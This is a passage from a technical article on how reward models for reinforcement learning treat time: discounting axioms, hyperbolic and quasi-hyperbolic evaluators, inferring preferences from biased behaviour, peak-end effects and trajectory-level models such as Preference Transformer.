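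Pitis also proved, for a finite number of states, that an agent's loss of true utility is a linear function of its losses under the fixed-γ reward. An agent close enough to the optimum by one measure is therefore close by the other. Further from the optimum, a policy can score higher under the fixed-γ reward and still have lower true utility, as in the cliff example. Pitis suggests that general-purpose preferences may be so complex that no agent, human or artificial, ever reaches the optimum. If so, a reward should be judged by whether it ranks imperfect policies correctly.

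The theorem also implies that demonstrations by a perfect expert can't show whether the discount varies, because some fixed-γ reward explains them equally well. But fixed-discount and varying-discount models can rank imperfect behaviour differently, and imperfect behaviour is what evaluators see when they compare clips of a half-trained agent.

### Preferences over histories

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reaches almost the same formula from a different starting point. The hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In the paper's framework, people rank histories (finite records of what an agent observed and did) and lotteries over them. The paper keeps the four axioms of expected utility in a slightly different version and adds a fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference.

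Let t be a single transition, meaning one observation and the action taken in response. Write t·A for history A with t added at the front. The new axiom requires that adding t to the front of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Nobody can observe the strength of a preference directly, so Bowling and colleagues express the condition through lotteries. A person must be indifferent between these two:

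- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin flips. Suppose t is an hour in a waiting room, A is a wonderful holiday and B is a dull one. Each lottery gives a 50% chance of the wait and a 50% chance of each holiday, and they differ only in which holiday the wait delays. The axiom requires the person to be indifferent between them. If γ(t) = 0.5, the wait halves the difference in value between the holidays, so in a fair coin flip the person would rather wait before the dull one. They become indifferent when the delayed holiday has a probability of 2/3 in both lotteries.

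The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each transition such that, for every history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

In the main step of the proof, we let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is t, and if we call its utility r(t), the equation for strength of preference becomes the formula above. The rewards are unique apart from their scale. An agent built for ordinary rewards doesn't need to know γ(t), because the designer can multiply each reward by the discounts so far before sending it.

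Without the fifth axiom, every step still has a reward, equal to the change the step makes in the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on the entire history. The axiom ensures that the reward depends only on the latest transition.

The traditional view also requires γ(t) to be the same for every t. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) proves that this version of the axiom implies a fixed discount, even without continuity. Without continuity, rewards may be lists of numbers in order of priority, with safety first, for instance. Someone with a fixed γ below 1 must therefore discount what comes next by the same fraction after every step, whether they spent that step in a waiting room or on a beach.

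### Why the limits on the discount differ

Meyer and Epstein gave an older argument that the discount can be at most 1. They assumed that every infinite trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If some action had a discount above 1, repeating it enough times before a valuable trajectory would push the utility past any bound.

Pitis avoids this conclusion because people in his framework rank prospects, so a trajectory that no prospect could produce doesn't need a utility. He points out that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate an impossible game in which someone plays e4 over and over. Even a possible trajectory can have an infinite total if it has probability zero, like the one in which the walker never trips. The only remaining restriction is that the weight on the future must fade in the long run.

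Considering only finite histories doesn't impose a maximum discount either, because the product of finitely many discounts is always finite. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) ranked lotteries over finite trajectories and added one axiom to expected utility, that the past shouldn't affect the ranking of what follows. Their discount can be any positive number. A stronger axiom, under which each part of a trajectory can be optimised separately, forces it to equal 1. Bowling and colleagues' limit of 1 is part of their axiom and doesn't follow from anything else. They show that if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, their axiom is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's condition on the past.

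Bowling and colleagues allow γ(t) to equal 1 throughout an endless task, which Pitis's horizon continuity generally excludes. They compare two policies that never stop by cutting the histories off after n steps and checking whether one policy is better for every sufficiently large n, so the totals may grow forever. However, they don't allow a discount above 1 at any step, while Pitis allows it at some steps as long as the weights eventually shrink toward zero.

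### What evaluators can actually compare

A prospect includes everything the agent would do in every situation it might reach, so no evaluator can observe a whole one. Pitis concedes that there is "no obvious way in which preferences over abstract prospects can be empirically expressed". His axioms also require people to rank prospects that start in different states, although an agent only chooses between prospects that start from its current state. He replies that a designer faces a similar choice when deciding what internal state to give the agent without being sure which history that state represents. This comparison may support the axioms as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't provide data for training a reward model.

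Clips are easier to compare, but they leave undefined whether the evaluator should judge the outcome or the decision. If a delivery robot crosses a road without looking and no car comes, an evaluator who judges the outcome will call the clip a success, while one who judges the decision will call it reckless. The second evaluator also has to guess what the robot would have done if a car had come. Someone who switches between these standards can prefer clip A to clip B on one occasion and B to A on another, which violates asymmetry. Pitis concludes that learning from trajectories, as Christiano and colleagues did, needs extra assumptions that researchers don't always state.

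Bowling and colleagues' framework resolves the ambiguity in favour of outcomes. Each history has a utility, and a risky policy is worth the average utility of the histories it might produce. A reward model that relies on this will misread the ratings if evaluators judge decisions instead. When they mark down a reckless crossing that happened to end safely, the agent is penalised for the risk twice, once in the clips where nothing happens and again in the clips that end in a crash, and becomes more cautious than the evaluators want.

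Even evaluators who judge only outcomes would have to answer strange questions about gambles. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers r(t) and γ(t) from preferences by comparing a transition with the same transition done twice. If doing it once is worth 1 and doing it twice in a row is worth 1.8, then γ(t) is 0.8. To measure each of those utilities, the evaluator must consider a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and find the chance of the best one that makes the gamble exactly as good as the outcome being measured. Ordinary comparisons of two clips don't involve gambles, and a robot's camera produces far too many different images for anyone to test every transition.

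A designer could train a second network to predict γ(t) alongside the rewards, but the fit would be fragile. Adding a constant to every reward would then affect comparisons even between equally long clips, because it adds more to the clip with the higher discounts. Small errors in the discounts also have large effects. Pitis notes that raising the discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10%. He suggests it may be easier to ask people about long-run totals, such as how much being in one situation now should count towards being in another later. A designer can also set the discounts by hand, as White did for the taxi, but they then reflect the designer's view of what matters, and we learn nothing about the evaluators' view.

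## The case for modelling evaluators as hyperbolic discounters

The third view starts from how people actually choose, whereas the previous two start from what coherent preferences would look like. It holds that a reward learner should model evaluators' biases and use that model to infer what they value from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a sensible choice plus random noise may predict very well that this person will smoke tomorrow, but it will also imply that they value smoking above quitting. An AI agent trained on the inferred reward would buy them cigarettes.

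Ignoring evaluators' biases can make a reward model less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias, including hyperbolic discounting, and had a program infer their rewards from their behaviour. When the program assumed that people were rational apart from random noise, its estimates could be worse than its initial guess.

### Two curves that fall fast at first

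In the hyperbolic weight from earlier, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), a larger k means more impatience. Economists often use a simpler substitute, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson introduced:

d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every later step

Here δ is a constant discount factor, and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. A β below 1 expresses present bias, while β = 1 reduces the formula to exponential discounting. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), this formula approximates hyperbolic discounting in discrete time and keeps the mathematics tractable.

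The table compares three curves that all halve a reward's weight in the first step.

| Steps away | Exponential (γ = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.625, δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.048 | 0.007 |

The exponential curve continues to halve at each step. The hyperbolic curve keeps two-thirds of its value in the second step and 92% in the eleventh, while the quasi-hyperbolic curve keeps 80% in every step after the first. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter therefore changes their mind only when one of the options becomes immediate, but a hyperbolic discounter can also do so while both rewards are still in the future.

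Either curve is easy to put into a reward model when evaluators compare clips. With hyperbolic weights, the partial return becomes

R(A) = r(A, 0) + r(A, 1)/(1 + k) + r(A, 2)/(1 + 2k) + …

and nothing else changes. Demonstrations are harder to model, because what a person does now depends on what they expect to do later.

### Three ways to use a gym membership

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying costs 1. One step later, at the gym, the person can exercise at a cost of 16 or go home after all. Exercising brings a benefit of 30 one step after that. Going home is worth 0, and the weights are d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so the full plan has these values:

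- From the start: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1
- From the gym door: −16 + 30/2 = −1

The plan looks worthwhile until the person arrives at the gym, where going home is better. (The quasi-hyperbolic weights in the table produce the same conflict, with values of +3 and −1.) The discount function alone doesn't determine what happens next. That depends on how the person handles the conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

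- A *resolute* agent keeps its first plan. It buys the membership and exercises, which is worth +1 from the start.
- A *naive* agent makes a new plan at every step and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind. It buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1.
- A *sophisticated* agent plans around its later choices. It knows that it would go home from the gym, so it never buys the membership and gets 0.

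The sophisticated agent avoids wasting money but still doesn't exercise. At the start, it would pay any fee below 1 for a contract that forced it to carry out the plan. Foresight doesn't cancel out present bias in economic models either. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* cites the result that sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents save less than exponential discounters.

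With exponential discounting, the conflict disappears. The plan is worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) from the start and −16 + 30γ from the gym door. The first value can be positive only if the second is, so anyone willing to buy the membership will also use it. All three agents buy and exercise if γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise they go home at once. Skalse and Abate prove that, under exponential discounting, the three kinds of agent coincide in every decision problem of this sort.

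A reward learner has to infer rewards from behaviour. If it assumes a fixed γ and sees that someone bought a gym membership and went straight home, it can explain the purchase only as noise or as a liking for memberships. An agent trained on the second explanation would buy more memberships. If someone else never joined, the learner might infer that this person doesn't care about fitness. Yet both people could have the same rewards as the resolute person who exercised.

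### Inferring what a tempted person prefers

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that jointly infers people's rewards and what kind of agent they are from their routes through a small grid of streets. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a donut store. Alice sets out on the shortest route to the cafe, but turns off at a donut store on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. A naive hyperbolic discounter would behave as Alice does. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the donut store, as a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would.

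Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 10 to Alice and a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). The first branch is 2 steps from the start, the second is 3 steps from the start, and the cafe is 3 steps past the second. Alice sets out for the cafe only if a meal there, weighted by 1/7, beats a donut weighted by 1/3, so the meal must be worth more than 23.3. She gives in at the second branch only if a donut now beats the meal weighted by 1/4, so the meal must be worth less than 40. Her walk therefore implies that the meal is worth between 23.3 and 40 to her, which means she prefers the cafe even though she ends up eating a donut.

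The program values an action by multiplying its reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay, and adding the expected value of whatever the agent does next. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict that next action. A naive agent assumes it will choose using delays measured from today. A sophisticated agent resets d to 0 when predicting each later choice, because every choice will be immediate when the time comes. Both choose with some noise, favouring actions they value more.

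The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the observed walks, the probability of many combinations of rewards, beliefs about which places are open, value of k, noise level and type of agent (non-discounting, naive or sophisticated). In one test, a person ate at the donut store on two walks out of three and took the long way to the cafe on the other. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A version that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe.

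This is weak support for the program. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the range includes an even split, and people's guesses about an imaginary walker can't establish what the walker wants. The other two experiments suggest that people find temptation a convincing explanation only when they have some background. A group of 120 subjects, who had already watched the walker go to the cafe twice, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another 71 subjects, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned plain preferences or mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut store, more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation fits a walk like Alice's only if the rewards fall in a narrow range, like the one from 23.3 to 40.

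### Estimating how people look ahead

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, take the rewards as known and estimate the discount function instead. This suits laboratory experiments, where the researcher sets the payoffs. Their method uses the times when a person switches from one action to another. The old action is better just before a switch and the new one is better just after, so the two must be equally good at the switch. They search for the discount curve that brings the two values as close as possible across all the observed switches.

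The curve has the form 1/(1 + t/b)^a, which is the ordinary hyperbola when a = 1. On endless tasks, Schultheis and colleagues need a to be above 1. Otherwise a steady reward would have an infinite total value, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. (Skalse and Abate avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.)

Schultheis and colleagues simulated two tasks. In one, a person receives a steady income and can spend it for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. A hyperbolic discounter spends at first and later switches to investing, while an exponential discounter's preference between the two doesn't change with time. In the other task, the person moves a point along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. They generated switching times from a known curve and added noise. In both tasks, the error was lowest close to the true curve.

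They had no human data, and their method assumes a particular kind of agent. At time t, the agent gives a reward at a later time τ the weight S(τ)/S(t), where S is the discount curve measured from the start of the task. These are the original weights multiplied by a constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The simulated investor is therefore resolute, meaning that it follows its original plan to spend first and invest later. A naive investor would plan every day to start investing soon and might never do it, and a method built for resolute investors would misinterpret the delay.

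*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out that an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning left out the clock that a resolute agent needs. The paper's agent, which keeps track of time, reached high returns faster.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a related idea on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model uses a mix of planners rather than a hyperbolic curve. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything beyond, and the mix changes with the situation. On episodes held back from training, the model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes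 people plan over the full future. The two methods learned consistent rewards, so in this study a more realistic account of planning improved predictions of people's behaviour without a comparable change in the preferences inferred from it.

Learning the discount and the rewards together is harder than learning either alone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) fit one shared reward function and a separate constant discount factor for each expert. They note that more reward functions fit the data when the discounts are unknown. Skalse and Abate prove that for non-exponential discounters, serious ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

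### When an exponential model is good enough

Hyperbolic models take a lot of computation because the Bellman equation doesn't hold for them. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a well-chosen exponential model could replace them. In one example, an app encourages people to do physical therapy. A person can head for a distant goal worth 1 or a nearer distraction worth less, and the app can send a reminder that briefly makes the person more patient. Failing to send a needed reminder can make the person miss the goal, while an unnecessary reminder is only annoying.

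They recommend γ = 1/(1 + k), which matches the hyperbolic curve over the first step. The exponential and hyperbolic columns of the table are matched this way. Suppose k = 1, and the goal is worth 1 and always comes one step after the distraction. If the distraction is available now, both models predict that the person takes it when it is worth more than 0.5. If it is five steps away, the person takes it only when it is worth more than 6/7, or about 0.86, but the exponential model's threshold is still 0.5, so a distraction worth 0.7 triggers an unnecessary reminder. The exponential model never overestimates the person's patience, so the app never misses a needed reminder.

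The proof assumes that moves have predictable results, that effort along the way carries no penalty, and that the app treats its reminders as fully effective. With an older rule, γ = exp(−k), the app also never misses a needed reminder under these assumptions. But this rule's γ is lower (0.37 when k = 1), so the app sends more unnecessary reminders.

Moore and colleagues then dropped some of the assumptions and simulated 1,000 random tasks, with five runs of each. The simulated people had a k between 0.1 and 5, and the app had to learn how their actions changed their situation. The exponential model earned more reward than the hyperbolic one, even though the people discounted hyperbolically and the app was given their k. The hyperbolic model estimated people's values more accurately, but its remaining errors more often made the app withhold a reminder that was needed. When the app did not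 have to learn how actions changed the situation, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app with perfect information.

This result doesn't carry over directly to reward models. The app's error is in a safe direction, since making people look too impatient only adds a few reminders. In a reward model, the same error inflates late rewards. An evaluator with k = 1 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 11 ten steps later. A model with γ = 0.5 would put the later reward at 1,024, and an agent trained on that estimate would sacrifice far too much to get the reward. Raising γ to 0.79 would correct the estimate for a ten-step delay but make it wrong for a one-step delay. Moore and colleagues leave open whether some exponential rate would be enough for inferring rewards. They also left preference reversals out of their simulations, although these are the main reason for using a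 hyperbolic model.

### Choosing among three kinds of evaluator

A modeller who gives up constant discounting has to decide whether evaluators are resolute, naive or sophisticated, and Skalse and Abate leave open which kind fits people best. The distinction mostly doesn't matter when evaluators compare finished clips, because they have no later choices of their own to predict. The timing of their judgements still matters, though. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that feedback given straight after a conversation with a language model may overweight surface qualities and underweight outcomes that emerge later. Such feedback resembles a choice made in the moment more than a plan made in advance.

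A modeller who uses demonstrations has to make some assumption about the demonstrator's biases, and the wrong one can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an AI assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

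Evans and colleagues treat the kind of agent as another unknown, and behaviour often provides evidence about it. Detouring around the donut store or signing a contract that enforces exercise suggests sophistication, while leaving a gym membership unused suggests naivety. This only works where people have such options and the learner can rule out other explanations.

The choice may not need to be exact, either. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed only noise. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed planning horizon, also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness.

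Chan and colleagues even found that a bias can make people easier to understand if the learner models it correctly. In a simulated driving task, the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four, so the learner could tell almost nothing about their reward function. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour gave the learner about half of the information it needed.

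Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by training a neural network to imitate how people plan, whatever their biases. They simulated naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters moving with some noise around 14-by-14 grids. They trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 98.5% of the maximum reward for the naive agents and 98.8% for the sophisticated ones. Assuming instead that the agents were rational apart from noise gave 77.3% and 74.5%, and assuming they were perfectly rational gave 52.8% and 51.5%.

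The network did much worse without known rewards. It earned 75.8% and 77.0%, about the same as assuming noise, and only because Shah and colleagues had first trained it to plan rationally. Without that training, it earned 2.6%. The data alone can't separate rewards from planning, since someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. Replacing exact planning with a neural network also worsened the results. When the simulated discounters made no random errors, an exact planner that wrongly assumed they were rational recovered 96% to 97% of the maximum, while the network that had learned their biases recovered 91% to 92%.

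These results suggest collecting some judgements on tasks with known rewards, such as games with fixed payoffs, to learn how evaluators plan. This would require evaluators to plan the same way on the tasks that matter, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

Resolute, naive and sophisticated discounters aren't the only possible kinds of agent either. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users of recommendation systems as having a rational part that decides whether to start watching and an impulsive part that decides how long to continue. These users discount by a constant factor, yet one who intends to watch a single video can end up watching ten. A learner that allows only for the other three kinds of agent would have to attribute the nine extra videos to impatience, enjoyment or noise.

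## The case for judging whole trajectories

The assumptions considered so far weight later rewards differently, but they all score a trajectory by adding up rewards for its moments. Some researchers think reward models should drop this shared assumption, known as time-separability, because an evaluator may care about features that belong to no single moment, such as whether things got better or where the agent was heading when the clip ended.

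If an agent can be in any of 10 situations at each of 5 steps, summing rewards over the steps takes 10 numbers, one for each situation, but scoring every possible trajectory separately takes 100,000. The serious proposals therefore depart from the sum only in limited ways.

### Habits and improving sequences

People get used to what they have. Economists model this by subtracting a habit from consumption, for example by valuing tonight's dinner of quality x(t) at

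u(x(t) − a × x(t−1))

where a, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the habit. Let a = 0.5, let u be the square root, and ignore discounting. Someone chooses between dinners of quality 4 and then 6 over the next two evenings, and dinners of quality 5 and then 4. If last night's dinner had quality 2, the first plan is better (3.73 against 3.22). If it had quality 8, the second is better (2.22 against 2), because a dinner of quality 4 would be a terrible comedown.

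This drops Koopmans's non-complementarity axiom, under which what came first cannot affect the ranking of what follows. It also implies a preference for improving sequences. For someone with a starting habit of 2, dinners of quality 2, 3 and 4 are worth 4.0 in rising order and 3.4 in falling order.

But a preference for improvement doesn't by itself refute separability, because an evaluator who adds up rewards but gives later ones more weight (γ above 1) also prefers the rising order. That evaluator violates only the impatience axiom. To detect a habit, a researcher has to change the first dinner and check whether the ranking of the later ones changes. Adding last night's dinner to the state would make the reward Markov again, as with Schwarz's wine.

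### When the news arrives

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed a recursion in which the date when uncertainty resolves can matter in itself:

U(t) = F(c(t), E[U(t+1)])

Here c(t) is consumption at step t, E is the average over what might happen next, and F is any increasing function. If F is linear in its second argument, this is ordinary expected utility. If F is curved, the person may prefer to learn the outcome earlier or later, even when they can't act on the information. The model drops the usual assumption that only the probability of each complete sequence matters.

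Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published the best-known special case in 1989, and Philippe Weil a similar one in 1990. On a convenient scale it is

W(t) = [c(t)^ρ + β × CE(t)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with CE(t) = (E[W(t+1)^α])^(1/α)

CE is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. The number ρ governs how willingly the person shifts consumption between dates, and α governs their attitude to risk. Suppose ρ = 0.5, α = −1 and β = 1, and the person consumes 1 at the first step and either 1 or 4 at the second and last, depending on a coin toss. If the coin is tossed before the first step, the sequence is worth either 4 or 9, with a certainty equivalent of 5.54. If it is tossed after the first step, the second step has a certainty equivalent of 1.6 and the sequence is worth 5.13. The person therefore prefers the early toss, even though the timing doesn't change the probability of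 any outcome.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) explain the trade-off behind such models in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*. No standard model can be time consistent, keep attitudes to risk separate from attitudes to time, and also allow people not to care when uncertainty resolves. The Epstein–Zin model keeps time consistency, while an alternative by Selden and Stux, also from 1978, gives it up. The alternative replaces the uncertain consumption at each future date with its certainty equivalent as seen from today, then adds up discounted utilities. In the example, the second step counts as 1.6 no matter when the coin is tossed, so the date of the toss doesn't matter, but the person may revise their plans when news arrives.

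Kubler and colleagues prove that, for a person who saves and invests, the alternative model's plans stay consistent exactly when the certainty-equivalent return on the best portfolio at each date doesn't depend on earlier luck. The two models then recommend the same choices. When the condition fails, inconsistency lowers the investor's welfare by about 1% or 4% in their examples, depending on how willing the investor is to shift consumption over time.

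There is only weak evidence that people care strongly about when they learn an outcome. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation that consumers in one well-known financial model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn their fate early. They also cite an experiment in which about 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing, and the premiums subjects would pay were negatively correlated with those the Epstein–Zin model predicted.

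When nothing is uncertain, as with a finished clip, the Epstein–Zin recursion ranks sequences exactly as a discounted sum does. The two could differ for an agent still working on a long job, since some evaluators may value an early warning that the job will probably fail even if they can do nothing about it.

### Peaks, ends and durations

Psychologists have found a more direct challenge to the sum. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, one hand spent 60 seconds in water at 14 °C. In the long trial, the other hand spent 60 seconds at 14 °C and then another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and when asked which of the first two to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long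 one.

On a scale from 0 to 14, average discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, 6 chose the short one. In a replication without ratings during the trials, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

No discount function can explain this majority. The long trial contains everything in the short one plus 30 more seconds of pain, so its sum is lower whatever positive weights we use. Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense and final moments. With a peak of 8.4, that average is about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The episode's length has little effect, which psychologists call duration neglect.

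Reward-model evaluators usually watch an agent rather than suffer themselves, but similar patterns appear when people are observers. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips, each in a short version and one three times as long. The best and worst moments and the endings predicted overall ratings well, while duration had no separate effect. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged a stranger's discomfort from a list of ratings made every five minutes, and considered the sequence 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4.

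Later tests confirm duration neglect more clearly than they confirm a special role for peaks and ends. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall evaluations, while duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all moments predicted evaluations about as well as peaks and ends did. Whether the experience improved or worsened over time had a weaker effect.

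Averages do even better for complicated experiences. In *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019), 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both happy and violent scenes, and average ratings predicted their memories better than peaks and ends did. Research reviewed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* suggests that people largely ignore endings when they judge whole days, and that the influence of peaks and ends fades within weeks.

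In the largest of these studies, *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) collected 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people in daily life over four weeks, then asked them how happy they had been. Peaks and ends influenced their answers beyond the average, but how much depended on the wording of the question and on whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

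If evaluators judge by averages, a sum still ranks clips of equal length correctly, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. When lengths vary, the rankings can differ. An evaluator who averages will rate ten minutes and an hour of the same annoyance as equally bad, while a sum makes the hour six times as bad.

### Weights that depend on the whole clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model that can represent such judgements. It keeps the logistic rule but replaces the partial return of segment A with

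S(A) = w₀r₀ + w₁r₁ + … + w₍ₖ₋₁₎r₍ₖ₋₁₎

The reward r at each step can depend on everything in the segment up to that step, while its weight w depends on the entire segment, including later steps. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns the rewards and weights from evaluators' choices. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. A model of this form could approximate the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the worst moment and half on the last. With equal weights and rewards that ignore history, the formula reduces to the usual model, apart from a scale factor.

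Kim and colleagues compared three reward models on simulated robots: one with Markov rewards and equal weights, one with history-dependent rewards and equal weights, and Preference Transformer. They labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves. They also repeated the comparison with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher total built-in reward for the task. The table gives the agents' average scores, where 100 is expert performance in the maze and walking tasks and a perfect success rate in the robot-arm tasks.

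| Task | Labels | Markov, equal weights | History-dependent, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Walking and hopping | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

The maze result is impressive engineering but weak evidence about how people judge trajectories. Preference Transformer's lead was almost as large when the labels came from a program that added up Markov rewards with equal weights. Its advantage there must come at least partly from producing rewards that are easier to learn from, as Kim and colleagues suggest.

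The walking and hopping tasks are more informative, because the lead over the Markov model appeared only with human labels. However, most of that lead comes from a single dataset, on which the Markov model's score varied greatly between runs.

A hopping robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons shows more clearly why history matters. The Markov model failed at this task because the robot's current pose doesn't show how many times it has already turned. Here too, a designer could keep a Markov reward by adding a counter to the state, but would have to know in advance that rotations mattered.

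Preference Transformer judges clips by weighted rewards, but it trains the agent on the rewards r without the weights w. Suppose a clip contains a fall with a reward of −2 and a weight of 0.8, and two good steps, each with a reward of 1.5 and a weight of 0.1. The evaluator's score is −1.3, which is worse than the score for a clip in which nothing happens. But the unweighted rewards add up to +1, so an agent that maximises their sum will accept the fall. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that fitting scores to segments and then using them step by step severely distorts learning. Their method updates the agent on whole segments instead, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

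Other researchers derive the weights differently. Verma and Metcalf's variant, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes them from a network that models how the robot's state changes. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions separately before combining them, because an evaluator might want a smooth arc when the robot carries something fragile but accept a direct path otherwise. *PrefMoE* (2026) criticizes such models for still treating all labels as coming from one consistent source.

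According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), most methods still assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward.

### Scoring decisions by regret

Knox and colleagues keep Markov rewards but change what evaluators are supposed to do with them. In their model, people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from optimal behaviour. Let V(s) be the total reward an optimal agent would collect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of segment A is

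regret(A) = V(start) − [R(A) + V(end)]

The logistic rule stays as before, with minus the regret in place of the partial return.

The paper's example compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it by the end of the clip. In the other, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash and −1 for a scrape. The partial returns are 0 and −1, so the usual model predicts that people prefer the first clip. But the first car went from a safe state with a value of 0 to one with a value of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car started in a state with a value of −1, received a reward of −1 and ended up safe, so its regret is 0.

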